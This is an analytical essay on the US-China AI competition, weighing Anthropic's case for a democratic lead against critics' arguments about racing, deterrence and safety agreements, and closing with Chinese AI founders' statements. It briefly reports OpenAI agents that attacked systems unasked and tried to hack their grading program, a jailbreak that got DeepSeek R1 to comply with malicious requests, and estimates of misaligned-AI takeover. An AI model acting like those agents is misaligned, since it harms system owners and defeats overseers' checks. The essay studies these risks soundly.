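| World market | American AI underpins the global economy, and Chinese firms compete only in a few autocracies | Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread, especially in poorer countries, because they are cheap and good enough |
| Cybersecurity | Democracies use better AI to close weaknesses in their systems | Chinese military hackers get further into critical infrastructure |
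| Rules | Democracies set the norms and gain leverage over Beijing | Authoritarian governments shape the norms |

In the 2028 scenario that Anthropic wants to prevent, China is still slightly behind the United States. Anthropic estimates that the American lead in 2026 is "at least several months", so by this measure the scenario looks much like the present, although the models of 2028 would be far more powerful.

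Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts to explain how a country with slightly weaker models could still win. *Intelligence* is about who builds the most capable models, *domestic adoption* about who puts them to work at home, and *global distribution* about whose AI the world economy runs on. *Resilience* means staying politically stable while AI disrupts the economy. Anthropic considers intelligence the most important front because better models attract customers and have military uses. But China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them more cheaply.

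Anthropic objects to calling the AI competition a "race" because the word implies a finish line after which one side has won for good. It prefers to describe a continuing contest for advantage. Yet the paper keeps much of the urgency of a race. It calls the competition "in large part a race for compute", and Anthropic hopes to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months.

The case for that lead rests on chips. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which forecasts that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Nvidia's advantage would therefore grow from 25-fold to 50-fold, not counting the chips that Google and Amazon design. Another study estimates that America would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions, as Anthropic is asking it to do. This ratio is lower because it compares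 the compute available to each country, while the Huawei figures compare the output of two firms.

Some critics expect a shortage of chips to push Chinese researchers into finding better methods. Anthropic replies that researchers find better methods by running experiments, which take compute, and that the resulting models can help with the next round of research.

Anthropic attributes how close China is in AI to talented researchers, distillation, and getting around chip controls by smuggling chips or renting access to them abroad. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Amodei had thought smugglers could hide $1 billion but not $10 billion. The Financial Times found Alibaba and ByteDance training their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia, which is possible because American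 export law covers the sale of a chip but not remote access to it. Amodei told Schneider in 2025 that renting worried him less because the owner can cut off access instantly, though he wanted to stop it eventually.

On safety, Anthropic reports that only three of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. None had disclosed tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a version of DeepSeek's R1 with a common *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These compliance rates are good evidence that the Chinese models were easier to misuse. The small number of published evaluations is weaker evidence, because labs may run tests without publishing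 the results.

Anthropic also points to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected partners in April 2026. With the model's help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model before an American one, the Communist Party could have used it first to break into American infrastructure.

The paper recommends that Washington close the chip loopholes, act against distillation and promote exports of American AI. The last recommendation sounds more like Altman than Amodei, but Anthropic supports American sales almost everywhere outside China. In January Amodei ridiculed the idea of winning by "spreading our tech stack around the world", but he was attacking it as a reason to sell chips to China.

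Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks they will go best when America has a large lead. It says a close race would push companies to release models without prudent testing, while a long lead would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules. It does not repeat Amodei's suggestion of devoting six months of that lead to safety.

### Terms for joining the coalition

Amodei returned to the idea of a coalition of democracies on 10 June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which says that AI will reset geopolitics at least as much as nuclear weapons did. A country with 100 million AI geniuses could assign ten million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence. He writes that a fight between that country and a rival three years behind might be like Second World War Marines fighting medieval swordsmen.

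Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. They would defend each other with AI, coordinate their safety rules, spread the economic benefits and help each other through unemployment crises. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for their own citizens. For the United States, Amodei suggests banning domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and stopping the government from buying personal data in bulk for surveillance. He would also give anyone facing government action access to AI as capable as the government's own.

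Democracies would start the coalition, but other countries could join by meeting its standards, and ideally the whole world would. The emphasis has changed since 2024, when Amodei asked outsiders to support a strategy to promote democracy. A monarchy might now qualify if it accepted real limits on surveillance and repression. OpenAI's tiers, by contrast, depended on a country's commitment to democratic AI principles and on keeping chips from China.

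He also wants strict rules for American companies. Independent evaluators would test the most powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that failed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described these ideas as going far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. Amodei sees a lead over China as what makes regulation feasible, whereas Altman had cited competition with China as a reason to exempt companies from state laws.

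### The argument in six premises

The case for a democratic lead can be written as six premises:

1. Powerful AI is near. In January 2025 Amodei thought 2026 or 2027 most likely. In June 2026 Amodei expected it if progress continued for another year or two, so his estimate had slipped by about a year.

2. Powerful AI can decide the balance of power. It could supply millions of expert workers for weapons, intelligence and science, and help to build its own successors. The comparison with Marines and swordsmen assumes a three-year gap, but Amodei told Schneider that two years was the most America could achieve. His argument therefore needs a shorter lead to matter a great deal too.

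3. Whoever leads shapes the rules. Anthropic argues that the political system in which people build the most advanced AI will influence how everyone develops and uses it.

4. An authoritarian lead is worse than a democratic one. Amodei ranks democracies second among potential abusers, so he is making a comparison. He thinks courts, laws and elections give citizens a better chance of restraining a government that has powerful AI, provided that they strengthen those protections in time.

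5. Chip controls can hold the lead. Amodei expects them to work for only a few years, so they do the most good if powerful AI arrives within that period. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, likewise reads the case for controls as resting on transformative AI within two or three years. Amodei says he would oppose chip sales even if it took much longer, because China will develop its own chips anyway and buying American ones would help it in the meantime.

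6. A lead makes safety agreements likelier. A country that is well ahead can afford to slow down, and Amodei expects it to negotiate better terms. China would also have to want an agreement, and he told Schneider that, as he understood it, Chinese officials had shown little interest when American delegations raised AI safety.

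## Would a lead make the world safer? The argument tested premise by premise

Most of Amodei's critics accept his first premise, that powerful AI is near, but argue that it makes racing more dangerous. The premise has also grown stronger since he first stated it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The serious disagreement is over what a country would gain by having such systems first.

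### How a better model becomes national power

Amodei argues in that essay that a Chinese lead would allow China to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replies that this skips several steps. One country could have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while the other has put AI into more factories, vehicles and hospitals. A country whose models score highest on benchmarks would still have to find the minerals for drones, make the parts, train the units that fly them and keep those units supplied. Bauschard wants anyone who warns of a Chinese lead to name a particular gap, such as an ability to attack American infrastructure in ways that American systems cannot detect, counter or recover from.

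Under the dominance doctrine, some level of AI gives its owner overwhelming power over everyone else, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) call a *decisive strategic advantage*. In *Against racing to AGI*, they ask how large a lead this would require. If AI advanced through numbered levels, a country at level 30 might well dominate one at level 15, but it is much less clear that it would dominate one at level 29. A rival that close could also catch up by stealing the leader's model weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies' security generally rates two or three on a five-point scale, where five would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state.

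Amodei can answer that small gaps won't stay small once AI systems do the research, so a one-level lead could grow to 15 levels. Cyberattacks also don't require minerals or assembly lines, so a lead of a few months could matter in cyberwarfare long before it mattered on a battlefield. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the faster AI improves itself, the more likely humans are to lose control of it, in which case no country has the advantage.

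The premise that powerful AI can decide the balance of power therefore holds most easily for cyberattack, where a country can use a better model immediately. To gain general military dominance, a country would also need a lead of years or one that grows quickly, and enough factories to exploit that lead. It would have to keep its model weights from being stolen, and its government would have to stay in control of its own AI systems.

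### Who would control the winning system

Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, thinks the last of those conditions will fail. In *The Hopium Wars* he calls the entente strategy a delusion. He describes the AI race as a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser.

Tegmark starts from the claim that people are closer to building AI that matches humans at essentially all mental tasks than to knowing how to control it. Amodei's strategy includes "scaling quickly", and if the West does that, Tegmark expects China to do the same and both to cut corners on safety. In his account, one of them then builds a system it cannot control, and the outcome is the same whichever side builds it. He adds that most current safety training teaches models not to say bad things, which is different from teaching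 them not to want bad things.

This is an objection to the premise that whoever leads shapes the rules, because a government can't use a lead to set rules if it doesn't control the system that gave it the lead. In a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, and that they can make it very small. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

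His reply supports an American lead only if American companies are much more careful than Chinese ones. In a passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects will run alignment risks that US companies "are carefully preventing". But earlier in the same essay he describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked computer systems without being asked to, and tried to hack the program grading their work. He says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and worries that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over much of the internet. American labs may still be safer than Chinese ones, but on this evidence the difference is one of degree.

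How much that difference matters depends on how likely loss of control is. Someone who thinks any rushed project would almost certainly end in disaster has little reason to care who finishes first, but a person who puts the danger at a few per cent and expects a Chinese victory to bring lasting tyranny has a strong reason to. Tegmark and Amodei disagree mainly about this probability, which no experiment has settled.

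Tegmark would avoid the gamble by going "full steam ahead" with *tool AI*, meaning controllable AI that helps with specific goals. Governments would treat anything more general like a drug awaiting approval, and its makers would have to show quantitatively that it was safe, as jet engine makers do. He expects each country to adopt such standards out of self-interest, as countries did for medicines and aircraft. But delaying a medicine doesn't expose a country to military defeat. If general AI gives military power, a government that waits for proof of safety has to trust that its rivals are waiting too.

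A government could also misuse a system that it did control. Katzke and Futerman (2025) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that a system able to overpower foreign armies would give whoever ran it unprecedented power at home. A race makes this worse, because the project has to move quickly and in secret, without public input. Amodei shares the worry. His premise that an authoritarian lead is worse than a democratic one still holds, provided that courts, legislators and voters can find out what their government's AI is doing. But a secret national project would weaken the institutions that make a democratic lead better.

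### How a lead looks to the side that is behind

In a *security dilemma*, one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which responds in kind and leaves both less safe. Washington may want a lead only as insurance, but Beijing has to consider what else the lead could do. Amodei described one possibility in 2024, when he wrote that the coalition's military superiority might bring an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. AI makes the dilemma harder to escape because, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes, it is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Two governments could honestly reach different conclusions about who is ahead, and each could plan for the worst.

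Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how 338 people, playing in pairs, behaved in a simple race of this sort. In each round a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

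The researchers predicted that players would take more care when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but they found no difference. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. The pattern in the title came from later, exploratory analysis. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind chose it more than those who were ahead. The effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis, so the evidence for it is weak, and two people playing a game are very different from two governments. If the pattern did carry over, an American lead would make American labs more careful and Chinese labs less careful, and a disaster in either country could reach the other.

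A government that is behind can also try to stop the leader. Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions that the case for racing to superintelligence depends on: that the first state to build it gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. To be decisive, the advantage would have to defeat nuclear deterrence, which works because a country under attack can still destroy the attacker's cities. A rival that expected to lose this protection would have reason to strike before then. It might hit data centres or chip factories with a cyberattack or conventional weapons, and gamble that Washington would not risk nuclear war in reply.

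Katzke and Futerman find only three ways to avoid this trap:

- The rival doesn't understand what superintelligence could do, which contradicts their starting assumption.
- The leader keeps its project secret, which is hard when the project needs enormous data centres.
- The rival thinks it can still win, which means that the leader isn't far ahead.

So the lead that would put Amodei's coalition in the strongest position is also the most likely to provoke an attack. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming American lead "could look like a closing window" to China, and cites a warning from FP Analytics that Beijing might respond by acting against Taiwan.

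There are good reasons to doubt that China would strike. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that an attack might not destroy the programme, and that it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. But it notes that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If he is right, China has less reason to attack, but the coalition's military "stick" is also weaker, because China could still retaliate.

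Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang would turn the threat of attack into a policy, which they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". Each power would deter the others from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any such project, with missile strikes as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could buy some time but doubt that it would last, because better algorithms would eventually let developers do without huge data centres, and one side could start a war by misjudging what the other was training.

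The Manhattan Trap applies to a lead meant to be decisive. Katzke and Futerman say that America can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. A smaller lead gives China less reason to strike, but it also provides less time and leverage.

### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman put the trade between safety and speed into a mathematical model, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. With two teams, it works like this:

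1. Each team has a capability, *c*, which depends on its talent, money and other resources.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). If the team wins, *s* is also the chance that its system causes no disaster.
3. Precautions cost time, so a team's speed is *c* − *s*, and the faster team wins.
4. A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If the rival wins safely, the team scores 1 − *e*. The letter *e* stands for enmity, which runs from 0 (the team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster).

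Suppose both teams know both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below *s* − *d*. Overtaking is worth almost *s* − *d* to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*, so the follower holds back as long as *s* is no higher than *d*/*e*. That is the most safety the leader can choose without being overtaken, so the chance of disaster is 1 − *d*/*e*, or zero once *d* is at least as large as *e*.

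| Size of the lead (*d*) | Chance of disaster if a rival's win is as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1) | Chance of disaster if it is half as bad (*e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |

Nobody knows how to measure *d* or *e* for real countries, so these percentages aren't forecasts. But they support part of Amodei's case. As he told Schneider, danger is greatest when the teams are level and falls as the leader pulls away.

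Danger also rises with enmity, which is a problem for the way he and Altman make their case. Export controls may raise the lead, *d*, but telling the public that a Chinese victory would be a catastrophe raises enmity, *e*. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. If a campaign to beat China raised the lead to 0.4 but also raised enmity to 1, the chance would rise to 60 per cent.

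Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that knowing more about capabilities can increase the danger. In one case, two teams have full enmity, and each team's capability could fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both teams know both capabilities, the average chance rises to 67 per cent, because teams that find themselves nearly level cut their precautions almost to nothing.

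Secrecy can also be dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. In that model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. The two results are compatible if teams are tempted to hurry when they know a rival is close, but an agreement to slow down requires each side to see that the other is keeping it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman left such agreements out of their model, along with theft and war.

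### What a lead can pay for

Amodei wants America to build a lead and then use part of it for safety. A leader that is 12 months ahead can stop completely for 12 months before the follower catches up. Slowing down gains the same amount of time. If the leader moves at half speed, the follower takes 24 months to catch up. The leader makes 12 months' worth of progress in that time, so it gains 12 extra months.

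Amodei's example was to spend six months of a two-year lead, or a quarter of it. The table compares that with two other choices.

| Lead | Spend a quarter | Keep three months in hand | Spend everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | About 3 weeks | Nothing | 3 months |
| 12 months | 3 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| 24 months | 6 months | 21 months | 24 months |

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels, if developers used it to advance alignment, could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. According to Bauschard, he also argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. A three-month lead is far too short to provide an extra year, and a 12-month lead would do so only if America used all of it and let China draw level. The measured lead has averaged seven months, which is also too short. On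 Amodei's figures, America needs either a much longer lead or for China to slow down too.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt puts the overall chance that misaligned AI takes over at roughly 40 per cent. He would expect perhaps 20 per cent if Anthropic led by three months and spent that small buffer on building AI more carefully, which is still a high risk for a case where the plan has worked. With a lead of two or three years, well spent on safety, he thinks the risk would be substantially lower, but he gives no figure and considers such a lead unlikely. These are one person's judgements, and the three months don't explain the whole drop from 40 to 20 per cent, since the first figure also covers worlds where a careless company leads.

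Greenblatt was describing one company's lead, which is usually much smaller than a country's. If America is a year ahead of China but its best lab is only three months ahead of the next American one, that lab can delay by only three months before its American competitor catches up. To use the other nine months, the American labs would have to slow down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that even Altman said, after the incident with OpenAI's agents, that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Amodei's plan calls for companies in democratic countries to coordinate, with government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.

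A lead may also shrink when it is most useful. Amodei thinks that pausing in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying the models of that time to make later ones safe was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The best time to use a lead is therefore late, when the models are powerful enough to learn from. But by then AI may be doing much of the research. If this made the follower four times as fast, it would cover a 12-month gap in three months. Greenblatt suggests that a country with far more chips could use as many as its rival does on capabilities and put all the rest into safety. He expects this to allow a moderate slowdown, but not a long one if AI research is already very fast.

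A country that races for years to win a six-month pause could easily lose more time for safety than it gains. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Much safety research also consists of tests for danger, which are of little use if competition keeps a company from stopping when a model fails.

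*America First* argues that slowing American labs would probably also slow open models made elsewhere, because their developers draw on frontier work. That would make a lead last longer. If half of a follower's speed came from copying the leader, a three-month lead would last six months after the leader stopped, but nobody knows the true share.

Most proposed safety laws would cost far less than any of these pauses. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander looks at bills that would make large developers publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test for catastrophic risks. He estimates that the tests might cost $25 million, while training a model such as GPT-6 would cost perhaps $25 billion to $75 billion. People at AI labs told him that delay and complexity would bring the total to about 1 per cent of training costs. He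 adds another 1 per cent for future laws that might require outside audits and chips that report their location.

Alexander assumes America has ten times China's computing power, which he considers equivalent to a lead of one to two years. Safety rules would reduce the advantage to about 9.8 times, which by his conversion would shorten the lead by three to six days. Selling China advanced chips freely would reduce the advantage to about two times, leaving a lead of only four to seven months. Anyone who opposes safety tests because of China but supports chip sales is therefore accepting a larger loss than the one they want to prevent.

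His estimate doesn't cover every kind of AI law. He thinks rules like Colorado's, which would make schools, hospitals and businesses assess their AI systems for discrimination every year, could slow AI adoption, the area where he expects China to compete hardest. His estimate also doesn't cover pacing, which is meant to cause a delay of months.

The argument also assumes that chip controls can hold the lead. By Alexander's figures, they appear to affect it more than any other policy does. But a tenfold advantage in chips should give a lead of one to two years, well above the measured one. Either that estimate is too high or much of the advantage is being lost through distillation, theft and published research. Chip controls can slow a rival, but they hold a lead only if companies also protect their weights and limit copying. Alexander points out that this is one way safety laws could help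 America compete, since California's law already requires large developers to report how they secure unreleased weights.

### Whether a lead brings an agreement

Since a lead alone is unlikely to buy enough time, the case for a lead depends heavily on the last premise, that a lead makes safety agreements more likely. The usual argument for racing treats the situation as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with that game and change the scores in two steps. The scoring is the same for both sides, and only the order of the scores matters.

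| Outcome for one side | Prisoner's dilemma | After adding the dangers of a race | After doubting that the winner could dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, a country gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance, because racing still never scores worse than holding back and scores better if the rival races. Restraint becomes the better choice only if an agreement is worth more than a lead that a country wins alone. They argue that an agreement is worth more because rivals who cooperate can share safety techniques, prevent misuse together and check on each other.

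With that addition, the game becomes what Katzke and Futerman call a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could make restraint credible because they could easily tell a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI. That seems optimistic, because companies now train their most powerful systems and their commercial products in much the same way. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

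In a trust dilemma, a lead can make an agreement easier or harder to reach. A country that is ahead can risk making the first concession, because it will still be safe if the other side cheats. But a country that is behind may fear that an agreement would make its inferiority permanent, and may prefer to wait until it has caught up.

The leader must also want to make the concession. Leopold Aschenbrenner, like Amodei, planned for America to "cash in" part of its lead for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that he assumed Washington would see a safety agreement as an important goal, when the Trump administration had announced its pursuit of "global AI dominance" and shown little concern for alignment. Since then, according to Amodei, the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He wants America to seek more coordination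 of this kind while keeping its export controls.

The premises are harder to defend together than separately. A lead big enough to dominate China would give America the most time for safety work, but it would also give China the strongest reason to attack, steal or race. A lead of a few months would threaten China less but leave very little time for safety work. The defensible version of the argument calls for a lead of perhaps a year, gained by slowing China's access to chips rather than by hurrying American labs. It assumes that American labs can keep their model weights secure and slow down together, that the US government will use the lead for safety, and that the Chinese government can see it doing so.

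## How Chinese AI founders speak of nation and rivalry

In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a race becomes more dangerous when each side dreads the other's victory. American lab leaders often explain why they dread a Chinese victory, while Chinese founders say far less about what an American one would mean. The best known of these founders, Liang Wenfeng, had given only two long interviews by the time his company became famous.

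Liang made his fortune with High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. In 2023 he founded DeepSeek to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work as well as people. He gave both interviews to Waves, a Chinese business publication, so he was talking to Chinese readers.

### From curiosity to contribution

In *The Madness of High-Flyer*, Lily Yu (2023) asked Liang why a hedge fund had bought 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips. He said the main reason was curiosity about what AI could do, and compared the purchase to a family buying a piano because it can afford one and has people eager to play. He wanted to test whether human thinking is essentially a language process, because if it is, AGI might grow out of language models. He also hoped to make large models cheap enough for small app developers, so that a few people and companies would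 not monopolise the technology. He hardly mentioned national rivalry. When Yu asked whether he would recruit from labs such as OpenAI, he said China had many suitable people for long-term work.

By July 2024, DeepSeek's cheap open model V2 had started a price war among Chinese AI companies, and Yu was asking Liang more about China as a nation. She raised the common belief that Americans invent technology while the Chinese apply it. Liang replied that "China should gradually become a contributor instead of freeriding", in the translation from ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He said that for more than 30 years Chinese companies had sat back and waited for better hardware and software to arrive every 18 months, and had ignored the Western-led communities whose work produced them. He thought the real gap between Chinese and American AI was between imitation and originality, rather than the year or two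 that people often cited.

Liang expressed national pride, but he began by acknowledging a debt to the West. He criticised Chinese companies and wanted them to do original research that people everywhere could use. Reich, who saw no threat in other countries' efforts to become more productive, would have had little objection. Liang did mention rivals, saying that OpenAI "is not a god" and might not always lead. But ChinaTalk points out that DeepSeek's mission statement mentions only curiosity about AGI, not competition, safety or the stakes for humanity.

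### How R1 became a national event

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Within two weeks its assistant overtook ChatGPT as the top-rated free app in Apple's store, according to Fortune (2025). American markets lost $1 trillion, and Nvidia's shares briefly fell 17 per cent. The Economist's *China is having another AI moment* (2026) explains that investors worried both because the Chinese model was good and because DeepSeek was giving it away.

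Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, recalls that the American investor Marc Andreessen called R1 an "AI Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that began the space race in 1957. The comparison presented a company's product as a challenge from a rival state, although the Soviet government built Sputnik and High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek. Six months earlier, Liang had said that the work on V2 was "quite ordinary" by American standards and surprised people because a Chinese company had done it.

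Chinese officials made DeepSeek a national matter too. CGTN (2025) reports that Liang appeared before Premier Li Qiang on 20 January, when few Americans had heard of him. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* describes state television footage of the youthful founder among grey-haired academics, officials and heads of state-owned conglomerates gathered to discuss government policy. CGTN, the state broadcaster's international channel, then introduced Liang to foreigners through excerpts from his Waves interviews. Its description of DeepSeek as a place for long-term research driven by curiosity was a fair account of what he had said and also good publicity for China.

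Eighteen months later, Chinese companies were measuring their success against R1. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, a woman at Moonshot's stand told a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, "This is the next DeepSeek moment!" Moonshot announced Kimi K3 that month, at least six months before Amodei had expected a Chinese lab to come so close to the best American models, according to Fortune (2026).

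### Chips and the distance to America

In the 2024 interview, Liang said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He returned to the subject in 2026, when DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in its first round of outside funding. According to minutes of an investor meeting that Zhang saw, which neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed, Liang said that every difference between China and America in talent, models and applications comes down to computing power.

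According to the minutes, DeepSeek thought it was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and hoped to cut this to three to six months. It had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. Outsiders had put the number at 50,000 in 2024, so either that guess was too high or the minutes are wrong. The largest models use roughly 800 billion parameters at a time, while the most advanced Chinese ones use tens of billions. Liang said DeepSeek couldn't afford to train a model of the larger size even if it spent all its new funding on computing power.

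He also claimed that DeepSeek got comparable results with about a twentieth of the American companies' computing power. Two years earlier, he had estimated that Chinese labs needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign labs, because weaker model design and training doubled the requirement and poorer use of data doubled it again.

The new claim is less dramatic than it looks if "comparable" means matching American models that are 12 to 18 months old, because much of the saving would then come from waiting. Amodei guesses that the cost of a given level of ability falls fourfold each year. If so, a lab that far behind should need only a quarter to an eighth of the original computing power. DeepSeek's own ingenuity would then account for a further reduction of about 2.5 to five times, which is still impressive.

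Liang had a reason to tell investors that resources explained everything, since he was asking them for money. But in 2024, when he had no plans to raise money, he had already blamed the chip bans. His complaint supports Amodei's view that export controls slow Chinese labs. It also makes DeepSeek's progress under those controls harder to dismiss.

Other Chinese executives have also acknowledged the American lead. At a summit in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, who ran Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of any Chinese company surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20 per cent. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* also reports that Tang Jie of Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, warned that the gap might be widening. American computing infrastructure was ten to a hundred times larger than China's. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn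 the US' lead is widening* (2026) reported similar warnings from Tencent, made days after two Chinese AI companies went public.

By June, Tang sounded more hopeful. Tan and Li report in *In AI race vs US, China eyes victory in lower prices* that he suggested Zhipu's GLM model could match Anthropic's Fable 5 before the end of the year. Fable 5 was then Anthropic's newest model, so Tang was predicting a lag of about six months, close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI has measured for Chinese labs since 2023.

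Chinese companies treat self-reliance mainly as a way round the controls. According to the minutes, DeepSeek was adapting its models to Huawei's Ascend chips, using its own programming language to depend less on Nvidia's software, and losing only 1 or 2 per cent of performance. The minutes list production capacity as the main obstacle to wider use of Huawei's best system. In July Huawei exhibited a machine that links 8,192 of its chips to make up for the weakness of each one. But Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese companies still trained their frontier models largely on foreign chips, which they accessed through partners abroad. In 2024 Liang had attributed part of the difficulty to Chinese chipmakers working from second-hand information, while Nvidia could draw on a whole Western technical community that knew what was coming next.

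### Openness as a gift and as a sales pitch

Liang told Waves that open source is "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". He said that researchers enjoy seeing others build on their work, and that a company earns respect by sharing it. He also argued that secrecy gives a company only a temporary advantage, as OpenAI's rivals had shown by catching up, so DeepSeek's lasting asset was a team that could keep inventing.

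Kai-Fu Lee, who heads the Chinese company 01.AI, described the same practice as a national strategy. GMT8 Press' *Li Kaifu* (2025) reports that he told a gathering of Chinese executives that open source would prove to be how DeepSeek had kept China from falling behind the United States. The two accounts are compatible, since a model released to the world is also available to every other Chinese company.

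Abroad, Chinese executives present open models as a way for customers to stay independent. Cherie Shi of MiniMax told Tan and Li that open models appeal to governments that want to run AI in data centres they control. In Paris in June 2026, Alibaba's chairman, Joseph Tsai, told Europeans that all their eggs were in one basket and suggested they "choose a second basket". The Trump administration had just blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's most powerful models.

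Chinese companies also pitch their models abroad on price. Speaking in Singapore, Zixuan Li of Z.ai compared the top American companies' products to Rolls-Royces and the top Chinese companies' to Mercedes. Shi said that many people in Shanghai and Hangzhou now measured the frontier by "how many people in the real world" used their models each day. This measure suits companies whose models are cheaper and slightly worse, but they haven't necessarily given up on building better ones. In the same month, Tang was predicting that GLM would match Fable 5. A cheap model also isn't always enough. MetaComp, a financial technology company in Singapore, began with open Chinese models, but discarded that work and started again with Claude after Anthropic released a feature for teaching the model repeatable tasks.

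### What the audience and the state do to the evidence

In these speeches and interviews, Chinese executives sound gloomier in Beijing than in Singapore or Paris. They are making a case for more support when they tell a Chinese audience about the chip shortage, and selling a product when they tell foreign customers that Chinese AI is cheap, open and nearly as good. They have little to gain in either setting from talking about beating America, so the scarcity of such talk is weak evidence about what they want. When they do describe a race, their language is mild. Lixue Xia, who runs the computing company Infinigence AI, said that energy, infrastructure and open source would drive China's growth in a race towards AGI, according to the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns.

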